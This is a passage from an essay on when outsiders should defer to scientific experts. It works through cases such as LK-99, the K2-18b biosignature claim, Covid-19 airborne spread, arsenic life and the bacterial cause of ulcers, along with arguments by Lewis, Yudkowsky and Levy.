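There are several reasons not to conclude from the replication tests that specialists are only a little better than anyone else, either in general or at judging claims about superconductors or signs of life on other planets.

A measurement can be replicated even if the interpretation of it is wrong. In social science the claim and the measurement are often nearly the same, as when a study finds that one group scored higher than another and the replication checks whether it does. Chinese researchers reproduced LK-99's drop in resistance in a sample full of copper sulphide, so that part of the finding replicated by the standard of the psychology projects, but the claim of superconductivity was still false. Specialists were useful on LK-99 because they knew what else could cause such a drop, and the replication tests hardly measure that skill.

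The simple P value rule fails for a similar reason. The possible signs of life reported on K2-18b were a three-sigma result, which corresponds to a P value of about 0.003. This is below the 0.005 cut-off, so the rule would predict success. But the rule worked on experiments where the main danger was a lucky result in a small sample. The doubts about K2-18b concerned the analysis and other possible sources of the gas, and a P value doesn't account for either.

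Surprising claims also start with lower odds of being true. About half of published social science findings replicate. If a forecaster is right 73 per cent of the time, for true and false findings alike, their endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 and raises a 50 per cent chance to 73 per cent. The same endorsement would raise a 5 per cent chance to only about 12 per cent. For claims as surprising as a room-temperature superconductor, knowing how often such claims have failed matters more than the forecasting skill that these tests measured.

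Laypeople also have less to go on when they judge claims about lead apatite crystals or the atmospheres of distant planets than when they judge psychology findings. Even someone who has never read a psychology paper has spent a lifetime watching people, and Hoogeveen and her colleagues set out to measure how useful that kind of intuition is. Specialists may have more to go on in physics, where a new claim has to fit with a large body of well-tested theory. Social psychologists have much less established theory to check a new finding against, and when researchers had to predict whether a theory would carry over to a new setting, they did no better than chance.

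Natural scientists do not always have the advantage, since the cancer researchers did worse than chance on the mouse experiments. They were judging published work that resembled their own, and they expected it to succeed. The physicists who commented on LK-99 were judging a claim from outside their circle, in an area with a long history of false alarms, and most expected it to fail. Both groups may have been following habit, which happened to give the physicists the right answer. Measuring how much of the physicists' success was skill would require their forecasts on many surprising claims, including some that turned out to be true.

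## What changes when the field itself is new?

The physicists who doubted LK-99 were judging a new claim in an old field. When the field itself is new, outsiders can still read what the specialists there think, but it tells them less, for up to five reasons:

- No track records exist. Nobody can say how often these specialists are right, so an outsider can't estimate how far their opinions should move a belief.
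- The people who chose to work on the question may be the ones who already believed in a particular answer.
- Researchers from several older disciplines may dispute which of them are the experts.
- Opinion can shift within weeks as the first good data arrive, so a quotation may be out of date by the time most people read it.
- Nobody has had time to run a survey or write a review.

Self-selection is the hardest of these to see from outside. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 scientists hear about a new idea. If it is true, 100 of them find it promising and start working on it. If it is false, 60 do. The rest go back to their own research. A survey of the people now working on the idea would find nearly all of them in favour in either case, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Phrenologists would presumably have endorsed phrenology for the same reason. The useful evidence is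 how many of the original 1,000 were unimpressed, but nobody counts them.

Few real questions suffer from all five difficulties at once, and an outsider who knows which ones apply can often work around them.

### Who were the experts on how Covid-19 spreads?

In early 2020 nobody had a track record on Covid-19, because the virus had only just appeared, but two groups had long records on related questions. Infection-control specialists had spent decades stopping diseases from spreading in hospitals, and many of them thought respiratory infections travelled mainly in large droplets that soon fall to the ground. Aerosol scientists had long studied particles small enough to float in the air.

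WHO said that COVID-19 spread mainly in large droplets from coughs and sneezes, as Allassan (2020) reported in *239 scientists call on WHO to recognize coronavirus as airborne*. In July 2020 Milton and Morawska (2020), supported by 239 scientists in 32 countries, asked health authorities to recognise that people could also catch it by breathing in much smaller droplets from up to several metres away. Their appeal was titled *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*. The signatories worked in virology, aerosol physics, epidemiology, medicine, building engineering and other fields, according to *We ignore COVID-19 airborne spread indoors at our peril* (2020), a press release from QUT, Morawska's university in Queensland.

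An outsider reading the news that week could have learned that the question was open, but not who was right. The 239 signatures didn't show what share of scientists agreed, because those who disagreed had nothing to sign. But the signers came from several relevant disciplines, so WHO's position was not a scientific consensus.

The outsider could also have looked at how strongly the letter worded each step of its argument. Morawska and Milton wrote that studies had shown "beyond any reasonable doubt" that people breathe out viruses in droplets small enough to stay in the air. They were a little more careful about the new virus, writing that there was "every reason to expect" that it behaved the same way. Researchers had found its genetic material in airborne droplets smaller than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and had shown that the virus stayed infectious in droplets of that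 size. These findings made airborne infection plausible, but they did not show how many people were catching the disease that way.

Credentials did not clearly rank the experts, because the ranking depended on how one described the question. Morawska is an atmospheric scientist, so if the question was how an infectious disease spreads, Anderson's scale would place her below the infection-control specialists, as someone from another field with relevant skills. But she was a leader in the study of how small droplets move around a room, a field in which those specialists were outsiders. The question involved both subjects, and nobody had a record of answering the two together for this virus.

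Part of the dispute was about the word "airborne", which to some people suggested a virus that lingered for hours and drifted down streets and through letter boxes. Hanage, the Harvard epidemiologist, said this was wrong and that the virus seemed most infectious when people spent a long time close together, especially indoors (Harvard Chan School's *Scientists warn about airborne coronavirus infection*). Two specialists could have agreed on how the virus spread and still given a reporter opposite answers about whether Covid-19 was airborne, just as Vickers's colleagues agreed on the physics of colour and voted differently.

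Responding to airborne spread could also be expensive. Health workers might need N95 masks, which filter out very small particles, according to KFF Health News' *Is COVID Airborne?* Hospitals that recirculated their air might need special filters and ultraviolet lamps, and paying for them would take money from treatment, according to Dyer's news report *Covid-19* (2020). An authority that has to weigh such costs may want stronger evidence before changing its advice than a scientist needs before signing a letter. WHO's wording was therefore an uncertain guide to how likely its own advisers thought airborne spread was. Individuals faced much lower costs. Morawska told The BMJ that the first thing to do was open windows, a precaution worth taking even for someone who thought she was probably wrong.

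WHO later added precautions against airborne spread to its recommendations, and scientists now widely accept that people often catch Covid-19 from the air of a shared room. Anyone who had accepted the official position in spring 2020 and not checked again would have missed this change. No survey could have helped at the time. The Durham team first polled scientists about Covid-19 in June 2023, and asked what caused the disease, not how it spread.

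### A possible sign of life on K2-18b

The April 2025 claim about K2-18b came from a team with excellent credentials, but it relied on an untested skill as well as an established one. Astronomers have identified many gases in the atmospheres of distant planets, but no one has ever correctly identified life on one.

The evidence came from a single observation on 25 and 26 April 2024, when the James Webb Space Telescope observed K2-18b for just under six hours as it passed in front of its star. During this transit, some starlight shone through the planet's atmosphere. Each gas absorbs particular wavelengths, so the planet blocked slightly more light at some wavelengths than at others. In *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b*, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2025) measured differences of 300 to 400 parts per million at mid-infrared wavelengths.

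The team first tried to explain the pattern with a model containing 20 gases. Only dimethyl sulphide (DMS) and dimethyl disulphide (DMDS) stood out, and the team could not tell them apart from the data. They then switched to a smaller model with only these two gases, methane and carbon dioxide, in which the evidence for DMS, DMDS or both came to about three sigma, the figure in the headlines. In the 20-gas model it was about two sigma, which is much weaker.

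The team got the three-sigma figure by converting Bayes factors, which they had calculated by comparing models with and without the gases. The factors were between about 17 and 45, meaning the data were that many times as probable if the gases were there. Three sigma, with its 0.3 per cent chance of a fluke, sounds more impressive. A month later, in *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b*, Luque, Piaulet-Ghorayeb and colleagues (2025) warned that expressing Bayes factors as sigmas is misleading. By September 2026, members of the Cambridge group had stopped making this conversion.

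A Bayes factor also depends on which alternatives the researchers include. Ethane is two joined methyl groups (each a carbon atom with three hydrogens), and DMS is two methyl groups with a sulphur atom between them. The methyl groups produce DMS's two strongest absorption bands, so ethane absorbs at nearly the same wavelengths. Luque and colleagues found that ethane fitted the data equally well. Sunlight can turn methane into ethane without any living thing. If researchers leave ethane out of the model, they attribute the signal to DMS, though either gas could have produced it.

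### What the first week showed

An outsider could have learned a good deal about K2-18b within a week. The paper was public. In it, Madhusudhan and colleagues wrote that three sigma was at the lower end of what scientists usually require, that their search for other gases might be incomplete, and that they needed more observations. The University of Cambridge's *Strongest hints yet of biological activity outside the solar system* (2025) also said that an unknown chemical process might be the source of the signal.

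The lead author's public remarks varied more. On 16 April he told The New York Times that it was "in no one's interest to claim prematurely that we have detected life". Two days later he described an ocean world teeming with microbes as the best current explanation of the signal, as Greenfieldboyce (2025) reported in *Are there signs of life on alien planet K2-18b*.

Outside specialists were more sceptical, and some gave reasons a lay reader could use. Oliver Shorttle, a planetary chemist also at Cambridge, told Gizmodo that a claim of life has to pass four steps. Astronomers must show that the signal comes from the planet, and that it comes from the gas in question. Researchers must then rule out non-biological sources of the gas, and show that living things could produce it there. Shorttle thought the claim had passed neither of the first two steps, although he added that they were outside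 his expertise. Someone who gave the claim an even chance at each step, assuming it had passed the earlier ones, would put the probability of life at about 6 per cent.

Shorttle's answer shows how the question was divided among disciplines. An astronomer could judge the spectrum, a climate modeller whether the planet had an ocean, and a chemist other ways of making DMS, but hardly anyone could judge all of it. An encouraging comment from one of them applied to only part of the claim.

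Ignas Snellen, an astronomer at Leiden University, gave Gizmodo the harshest opinion. He said he would have stopped the paper as a referee, and that press reports understated the doubts because "most of us are keeping our mouths shut". The later survey of astrobiologists partly supports him.

Three earlier analyses of K2-18b also gave reason for caution, because they had mistaken methane for water vapour. Two teams reported water vapour in the planet's atmosphere in 2019 from Hubble Space Telescope data, and Madhusudhan and others did the same in 2020 from the same observations. Other researchers warned that methane could produce a similar signal. In 2023, observations with the Webb telescope detected methane but not the water reported earlier. The introduction to the April 2025 paper includes this history, so an outsider could have found it there.

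### Seventeen months of argument over six hours of data

Because the team had posted its processed data online, others could test the analysis at once. Within a week, Taylor (2025) found in *Are there Spectral Features in the MIRI/LRS Transmission Spectrum of K2-18b?* that a flat line fitted the spectrum adequately. He compared it with six models that had a bump, a dip or both. Five gave no evidence against the flat line, and the sixth gave a Bayes factor of 3.4. He also pointed out that, according to the modelling the Cambridge team relied on, ethane should have been easier to detect than DMS if life on K2-18b produced enough sulphur gas to explain the signal. The team had not detected any ethane.

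Luque and colleagues combined the mid-infrared data with earlier near-infrared data. The mid-infrared features were far larger than the near-infrared ones, and a planet would need an implausibly hot atmosphere to produce them.

In *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (September 2026), Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues examined the disputed K2-18b signal again, testing more than 150 gases against it. They applied the same method to nine other planets, reasoning that a fault in the instrument should show up in all of them. Two other cool, medium-sized planets showed hints of complex molecules, as K2-18b had, and the seven hotter or larger ones did not. This is evidence that something in K2-18b's atmosphere is absorbing light. But ten molecules could explain its spectrum about equally well, and chloroethane, a simple chlorine compound, fitted slightly better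 than DMS.

| Analysis | Comparison | Bayes factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Madhusudhan and colleagues, April 2025 | DMS, DMDS or both against neither | 17 to 45 |
| Taylor, April 2025 | Bumps or dips against a flat line | No evidence in five tests, 3.4 in the sixth |
| Luque and colleagues, May 2025 | Both gases against neither, adding near-infrared data | 0.7 |
| The same, with the raw data processed afresh | Both gases against neither | 10 to 16 |
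| Binet and colleagues, September 2026 | DMS against no extra gas | 9 to 16 |
| The same | Chloroethane against no extra gas | 25 to 81 |

Someone who began by giving the gases a 5 per cent chance would end up at 70 per cent using the analysis with a Bayes factor of 45, but at 4 per cent using the one with a factor of 0.7. All six rows use the same few hours of mid-infrared observation, so agreement among them would not be independent confirmation.

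Only more observations can settle the question, and the two sides disagree about how many. Madhusudhan and colleagues thought that one to three more transits would raise the result to four or five sigma. Luque and colleagues estimated that it would take about 25 just to show, at three sigma, that the spectrum was not flat, though the number varied widely between their simulations. Webb can usually observe about four of the planet's transits a year, so 25 would take more than six years. By September 2026 astronomers had not published observations of a second transit in the mid-infrared. They had observed others in the near infrared and found at best marginal signs of DMS.

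At the end of 2026, astronomers agree that K2-18 b's atmosphere contains methane, dispute whether it contains DMS, and have not found life there. *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) calls the statistical evidence for DMS "highly disputed". *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) adds that non-biological chemistry might produce DMS, in which case even a confirmed detection would be weaker evidence of life.

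Self-selection and the lack of a track record caused the most trouble here. Madhusudhan and two colleagues proposed in 2021 that planets like K2-18b could be "hycean" worlds, with oceans under hydrogen atmospheres. His group then looked for signs of life on one such planet and has produced most of the papers that favour DMS. One of them, *A Systematic Search for Trace Molecules* (2025), argues that DMS deserves special attention because it is the only promising candidate for which theorists have proposed a large enough source. Those proposals include the 2021 hycean paper. People usually investigate ideas they find promising, so this doesn't make the group wrong, but several papers from one group should count for little more than one.

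A track record may never develop. Sara Seager, a planetary scientist at MIT, expects planets like this one to remain candidates indefinitely, because astronomers will probably never be able to confirm or rule out life on them. Rapid shifts of opinion were not a problem, though. The main doubts are still the ones specialists raised on the first day, about noise and about other sources of the gas. The biggest change came from the Cambridge group, which went from naming two gases to listing ten.

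### Bacteria that seemed to live on arsenic

A claim can seem to belong to a new field even when older fields can judge it well. On 2 December 2010, *Science* published a paper online in which Felisa Wolfe-Simon, of NASA's Astrobiology Institute, and colleagues reported that GFAJ-1, a bacterium from Mono Lake in California, could use arsenic in place of phosphorus, which every known organism needs. The bacterium also seemed to build arsenic into its DNA. NASA had promoted the work as a finding "that will impact the search for evidence of extraterrestrial life", which set off online rumours that the agency had found aliens. *Science* refused to release the paper early to correct the rumours, according to Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025).

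Critics attacked the methods immediately. According to Astronomy's *Science retracts controversial 'arsenic life' paper* (2025), they made two main objections. Phosphorus links the units of DNA into a chain, and chemists knew that similar links made with arsenic are unstable. The samples might also have contained traces of phosphate, a phosphorus compound, which the bacteria could have been living on.

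In its first week, the claim had peer review, a leading journal and NASA behind it, but it faced two objections that would have been surprising if it were true. Specialists in life on other planets had no tested record, but the claim was about a bacterium from a Californian lake. Chemists and microbiologists had been right about DNA and growing bacteria for decades, and their objections concerned those subjects. An outsider who identified the ordinary chemistry involved, and then looked for people who knew it, would have had good reason to doubt the claim within days. The main difficulty was working out who the experts were, and the way NASA announced the finding made that harder.

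The research team's silence was a less reliable guide. The team largely ignored online criticism and dealt with objections through journals, according to Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*. Its failure to answer bloggers in December 2010 was therefore weak evidence that it had no answer. *Science* printed formal objections from several critics in 2011.

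The decisive evidence came in 2012, when two groups published experiments that failed to repeat the finding. One found no detectable arsenate, the arsenic counterpart of phosphate, in the DNA of GFAJ-1 grown with plenty of it, according to the references in The Scientist's *Retraction of Controversial Arsenic-Life Paper Stirs Debate Among Scientists*. Science Chronicle's *At long last, Science retracts controversial, hyped up paper on ‘arsenic life’* (2025) notes that contamination explained the original result, and nobody had found deliberate fraud.

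*Science* did not retract the paper until 24 July 2025. Its editors said they had expanded their criteria for retraction, and the process began after a *New York Times* reporter asked them about the paper in 2024. The research team still stands by its findings and objects to the retraction. David Sanders, a Purdue University biologist who had long called for a retraction, blames peer reviewers, editors, journalists and the team itself in *The ‘arsenic life’ paper’s retraction is good* (2025). For 13 years, anyone who checked only whether the journal had retracted the paper would have concluded that it was sound. The absence of a retraction is very weak evidence for a claim, especially when nobody suspects misconduct.

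### Public tests

An outsider needs expert opinion less when anyone competent can test the claim and everyone can see the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a true claim passes a test 80 per cent of the time and a false one passes 1 per cent of the time. One pass would raise a 5 per cent chance that the claim is true to 81 per cent, slightly more than the three independent endorsements did in the earlier example. One failure would lower it to about 1 per cent. The outsider doesn't need to know how reliable the specialists' judgement is, which nobody knows in a new field.

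The most familiar kind of replication is easy to do, and it largely settled within weeks whether LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor. Testing the claim that a bacterium could build arsenic into its DNA took much longer, because researchers had to grow the bacterium and purify its DNA without contaminating it.

Nobody could run a quick, decisive experiment on how people infected one another with Covid-19, so researchers had to reconstruct individual outbreaks, such as one in a poorly ventilated restaurant. Reasonable people could interpret this evidence differently, which is partly why expert opinion mattered so much and took so long to settle.

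Open data let others test an analysis without repeating the observation. Taylor needed only the file that the Cambridge team had posted, and if he had found clear bumps in the spectrum, the claim would have become more credible. Reanalysis can show that data are too weak to support a conclusion, as it did for K2-18b, but it can't show whether the gas is there. An outsider should also check who did the reanalysis, because a critic from another university is less likely to share the first team's assumptions.

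Mathematics has the strongest public test. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof that a computer checks step by step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that researchers can therefore trust a proof even if an AI produced it. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, since dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it.

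With a proof of this kind, it hardly matters how many mathematicians find the result surprising or what they think of the person who announced it. Specialists still have to confirm that the statement in the computer's language matches the one mathematicians intend. That is much less work than judging the proof, and for a well-known conjecture they may have done it years before anyone finds a proof.

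## When is it reasonable to disagree with the experts?

A computer can check a proof for anyone, but most claims can't be checked this way. An outsider may read everything the specialists think about a claim and still think the evidence supports the opposite conclusion.

### Giving your own opinion one vote

Gregory Lewis, a former doctor, argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that outsiders should nearly always defer to experts. Epistemic modesty means estimating how likely you are to be right from facts about people like you as well as from the arguments. In the strong version Lewis defends, your own conviction should count for no more than that of one epistemic peer (someone equally good at judging the question), and for less than an expert's.

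Lewis imagines two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who have discussed all the evidence about whether a tree is an oak. Adam is still 80 per cent sure that it is, and Beatrice puts the chance at 40 per cent. A third person, Oliver, knows nothing about trees and has no reason to favour either of them, so his best estimate is 60 per cent. Adam also has no reason to think himself the better judge, so Lewis thinks he should move to 60 as well. If Adam stays above 60 because the leaves look so convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since they are why he started at 80.

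If people's errors are independent and centred on the truth, the average of 10 guesses is typically about three times as accurate as one guess, and the average of 100 is ten times as accurate. An amateur's opinion adds almost nothing to an expert's, because the expert's is so much more accurate.

Averaging people's estimates doesn't always work, as Lewis shows with an example from the software developer Hal Finney. Two people each see a different one of two tossed coins, and both see heads. Each reports a 50 per cent chance that both coins are heads, so the average is also 50 per cent. But once they hear each other's reports, both can be certain, because someone who had seen tails would have reported zero. Averaging suits people who have weighed the same evidence differently, whereas specialists who hold different evidence can justify more confidence together than any of them has alone.

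His practical rule is to find the group most likely to know the answer, believe its members if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. Anyone who thinks the experts are wrong should ask themselves, "How are you better?" Showing that economists have political biases isn't enough, because amateurs have them too and know less economics.

Someone with a new argument should estimate what experts would think after hearing it, then publish it and see whether the estimate was right. Lewis describes a bet that would test this, in which a dissenter and a sceptic hire an expert to read the argument, and the sceptic pays the fee only if the expert's view shifts significantly towards the dissenter's.

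If everyone deferred to the experts, nobody would discover anything. Lewis therefore suggests keeping two estimates, one from your own reading of the evidence and one that also takes other people's views into account. A researcher can then spend years on an idea she thinks is probably wrong. She should publish the estimate from her own reading, because otherwise others will count the same opinion twice. Suppose Adam's own estimate is 80 per cent and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 40. The average is 53, but if Beatrice moves to 60 to take account of Adam's view before she reports hers, the average rises to 60.

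Strong modesty also seems to defeat itself, because few epistemologists accept it and a modest person should apparently defer to them. Lewis can only suggest exempting modesty from its own rule, which he admits is inelegant. The bigger problem for an outsider judging a scientific claim is deciding whom to defer to.

### Judging how people reason

Lewis and Oliver Habryka discussed that problem in 2018 at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Habryka, who worked on designing online discussion sites, agreed with much of the theory but thought that people who followed it naively would go wrong.

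Lewis's example was whether God exists. Most theologians think so, but most philosophers don't. He added that philosophers of religion, who study the question most closely, lean towards belief, perhaps because believers are more likely to take up the subject. He admitted that a person could keep adjusting who counts as an expert until the answer suited them.

Habryka would give more weight to how people reason and less to what subject they know. He pointed to superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, who often beat specialists. If a friend explained how she had concluded that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, he might trust her over professors whose methods he couldn't see. He treated mathematics differently because its methods have worked repeatedly. If someone claimed to have disproved the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets,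 he would be confident that they were wrong.

Lewis replied that a stranger's two hours of online searching about Iraq would hardly change your mind, since thousands of people had studied the question for far longer, so your own two hours should hardly change it either. He agreed that a superforecaster with a better record than an intelligence analyst deserves more trust, but he doubted that many people have friends that good. He also asked how carefully Habryka had checked the records of the people he trusted.

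Habryka was right that an outsider can do better than a plain average of experts by giving more weight to those with good records. He also claimed that small improvements in general reasoning greatly improve judgement in almost every subject, but he supported this only with his impression of history. The replication forecasts give that claim little support, since people with more training in research methods did no better than undergraduates on the 29 Covid-19 claims.

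Habryka said he would be torn if he had to choose between an average physicist and a superforecaster with a week to study cold fusion. A good forecaster given a week on LK-99 would probably have looked up the earlier failures and read what specialists had written about the data, so their skill would have been largely in using experts well.

### When nobody gains by fixing a mistake

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on artificial intelligence and decision theory, rejects deference to experts as a general rule. He argues that an outsider can see a mistake without being cleverer than the experts, because experts can keep making it if nobody who could correct it would gain by doing so.

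He does defer to stock market prices. Anyone who spots a mispriced share can make money by trading it, and the trade helps correct the price. Thousands of well-paid people look for such errors, so an amateur who thinks they have found one is almost certainly wrong.

Only the Bank of Japan could change its policy, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. Yudkowsky believed economists such as Scott Sumner, who argued that the Bank was creating too little money. When a new governor greatly increased the money supply, the economy, which had been shrinking, grew by 2.3 per cent.

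Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. The people who decide may not be the people who benefit. One side may know something that the other can't verify. Or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that nobody gains by leaving on their own, although all would be better off leaving together. Research funding can get stuck this way because a project needs both a researcher and a funder. If researchers want citations and funders want prestige, a useful project that brings neither won't happen. One public-spirited researcher can't change this without a public-spirited funder.

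Yudkowsky's other main example is his wife's severe winter depression. A standard light box hadn't helped, but a trip to Chile had. He found no study of much brighter light at home, so he spent about $600 putting up 130 bulbs. Her symptoms mostly went away the first winter, and improved less the next, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

These examples are weak evidence that outsiders can beat experts, and he calls both cherry-picked. We can't tell what caused growth from one period of it, or whether a treatment works from one patient's recovery. A reader commenting on the online edition noted that Japan's output per working-age adult had grown by 1.4 per cent a year from 1992 to 2007, not far behind 2.0 per cent in the United States. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky had taken his view of the Bank from economists with good records, which a modest person who understood no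 economics could also have done.

In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky writes that it is far easier to pick the right expert in an existing dispute than to make an original contribution. He compares this to guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race instead of winning it yourself. Someone might improve on the world's knowledge up to twice in a lifetime, after years of work, but can often choose a side among experts.

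He also warns that anyone who looks for a broken system will always find one. Attacks on string theory had given Yudkowsky a low opinion of theoretical physics, and he bet $25 at even odds that nobody would find the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted. Experiments had by then ruled out 90 per cent of its possible masses. Assuming every mass was equally likely, his bet made sense only if the prediction had started with less than about a 91 per cent chance of being right. Physicists found the particle in the remaining 10 per cent of the range.

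By Yudkowsky's reasoning, an outsider should have trusted the specialists on LK-99. The recipe was cheap, any laboratory could try it, and a team that confirmed the claim would have become famous. K2-18b is different because a few groups share scarce time on one telescope, and the field may not learn the answer for years. An outsider who sees why the experts are stuck still can't tell whether the gas is there, because they can't make the observations either.

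### Tests that both sides can use

An outsider who defers, and one who picks a side, both need to know which experts to trust. Goldman's five sources of evidence were supposed to help with this. Levy accepts that they track something real, but argues that novices can't use them to find out whether they are trusting the right people. He goes through them one by one:

- **Answering objections.** A well-prepared industry spokesperson can outshine a real expert who is a poor debater. A layperson can recognise a smooth answer, but not a correct one.
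- **Agreement among experts.** Agreement counts for little if experts merely follow one another, yet scientists have to rely on one another. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and ignores lines of research that colleagues have abandoned. Only someone who knows the field well can tell healthy reliance from groupthink.
- **Appraisals and credentials.** The novice must know which appraisers to trust, which is the original problem again. A dissenter with few citations may have done poor work, or an established group may be ignoring a critic.
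- **Interests.** Both sides usually have some, and their effects can be hard to see. The tobacco industry paid for research into real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking.
- **Track record.** In a lasting dispute, the two sides disagree about whether past predictions came true. If the record were plain, Levy argues, people would already have used it to settle the matter.

According to Levy, people use these tests only to extend trust they already have. A *New York Times* reader believes an expert whom the paper introduces with a job title and a university, and a Fox News viewer does the same with an expert on Fox. Both respond sensibly to the cues. If only one of them ends up with the truth about climate change, it is because that person started from a better source, not because they checked more carefully.

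Levy compares a novice who chooses between experts to a trespasser, someone who judges questions outside their own field. He thinks it would help more to change what people see, so that reliable sources reach a larger audience. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, trade associations and stock exchanges partly replaced personal reputation. He wants something similar for information, but he worries about who would control it.

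### Claims that nobody has organised around

Levy's examples are long disputes, such as those over climate change, Covid-19 vaccines and lockdowns. The tests settle some questions early, and those never become long disputes, so his examples can't show how often the tests work when a claim first appears.

Most of the obstacles Levy describes were missing in the first weeks of the LK-99 debate. No industry had trained spokespeople or set up friendly institutes. The critics worked at universities in several countries, and no campaign had brought them together. Levy accepts in a footnote that training and citation patterns can separate reliable experts from cranks, and doubts only that they can expose sophisticated imitators. Such imitators have had little time to gather around a week-old claim.

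The claim also failed quickly and in public. Levy could reply that most people read about the failure in a newspaper they already trusted, but this time people with different sources got the same answer. Even Manifold, where enthusiasm had driven up the price, resolved the question as "no". Someone who had believed the enthusiasts could see the mistake and trust them less next time.

The tests can even count against a source that the novice trusts. For example, chemists' specific objections gave outsiders a reason to doubt the arsenic claim that NASA and *Science* had backed. Those outsiders still had to trust chemists, so Levy is right that the tests don't work without some prior trust.

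Levy's argument is stronger when a new claim joins an old dispute. The CDC's new text on vaccines and autism followed decades of argument in which each side could point to experts, money and motives. The K2-18b dispute is somewhere in between. No campaign is keeping it going, but the research groups still disagree after seventeen months. A novice who wants to know which group relies too much on its own earlier work faces the kind of question Levy thinks only specialists can answer.

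### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

Deferring to experts works badly when most of them are wrong, as they were about ulcers. For a long time, doctors blamed excess acid, often brought on by stress. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at the Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, found that a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, could overrun the stomach. Barry Marshall, a hospital physician, began working with him in 1981, as Weintraub (2010) recounts in *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*.

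Every patient in their study who had an ulcer in the duodenum, just below the stomach, was also infected. JYI's *Delayed Gratification* reports that microbiologists started projects to look for the bacteria after Marshall presented the findings at a workshop in Brussels. But many gastroenterologists, who specialise in the digestive system, called the theory "preposterous". Many of them believed such bacteria could not live in the stomach.

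The dissenters were doctors, and Warren's job was to examine stomach tissue. Their early evidence was good but incomplete. Many people without ulcers also carry the bacterium, and an ulcer might have made infection easier rather than being caused by it. It was reasonable for specialists to ask for more evidence, but not to scoff at the idea.

Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but not an ulcer. His experiment therefore did not prove that antibiotics could cure ulcers, although *The Bacteria and "The Guinea Pig Doctor"*, an article from the American Museum of Natural History, says it did. Stronger evidence came from trials in which ulcers were much less likely to return once antibiotics had cleared the infection. In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected patients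 with ulcers. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

An outsider who deferred to gastroenterologists about ulcers in the mid-1980s would have stayed wrong for years, while one who also asked microbiologists would have found the question open. Yudkowsky's approach suggests a reason for the delay. Drug companies sold acid-reducing medicines that patients took for years, so they had little reason to test a short cure. But companies have just as little reason to test a cheap remedy that doesn't work, so poor incentives can explain why nobody has tested an idea but are hardly evidence that it is true.

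### Drifting continents

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and matching fossils and rock formations lie on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea, and some explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk.

The critics' best objection was to Wegener's proposed cause. He suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides moved the continents, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these forces were far too weak. But something else could have moved the continents, and the matching rocks still needed an explanation. Similarly, doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain decades before anyone knew how.

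Wegener was an outsider to geology, but some of his supporters were geologists. Alexander du Toit, who worked in South Africa, where continental drift met less resistance, collected detailed matches between his country's rocks and South America's. Arthur Holmes, in Britain, suggested that slow currents in the hot rock beneath the continents could carry them along, which was close to the modern view. In the 1960s, magnetic patterns in the ocean floor showed that new floor was forming at ridges and spreading outwards, and within a few years most geologists had changed their minds.

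In 1930, a layperson had reason to think the question of continental drift was open, but no good reason to be confident that Wegener was right. Critics objected more to his mechanism than to his observations, and specialists who knew the rocks of the southern continents well took him seriously. The early supporters of the bacterial theory of ulcers also included scientists with relevant training, and others could examine the evidence. Neither case shows a layperson's own argument defeating a whole field. The laypeople who got these questions right early were probably following a minority of specialists.

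### The dissenters nobody remembers

Lewis thinks many more mavericks have been wrong than right, but he gives no count. Counting them would be difficult, because people write about Marshall and Wegener but seldom about the dissenters who were mistaken.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose specialists reach a consensus on 1,000 questions and are wrong about 20. A different qualified dissenter challenges each of the 20 wrong answers, and the same happens to half of the 980 correct ones. That makes 510 dissenters, of whom about 4 per cent are right. If people remember all 20 who were right and only 10 of the others, two-thirds of the famous dissenters will have been right.

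Early interest from specialists in a neighbouring field, such as the microbiologists in Brussels, could make it a good deal more likely that a dissenter is right. If 60 per cent of dissenters who were right attracted such interest, and only 5 per cent of those who were wrong did, about a third of the dissenters who attracted it would be right. An outsider should then take the idea seriously but still expect it to fail.

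Some forgotten dissenters were on the right track. In 1940 A. Stone Freedberg of Harvard found curved bacteria in the stomachs of ulcer patients, but his boss told him to stick to cardiology. His case shows that a field can drop a good idea without refuting it, though not how often this happens.

People also use past mistakes to argue against judging claims by their plausibility. A reader of Science-Based Medicine, a website that examines medical claims, argued that this standard would have ruled out citrus fruit for scurvy 300 years ago. The site's writer wasn't persuaded, because people then had little except experience and myth on which to judge plausibility. An objection based on well-tested chemistry deserves more weight than one based on 18th-century medicine.

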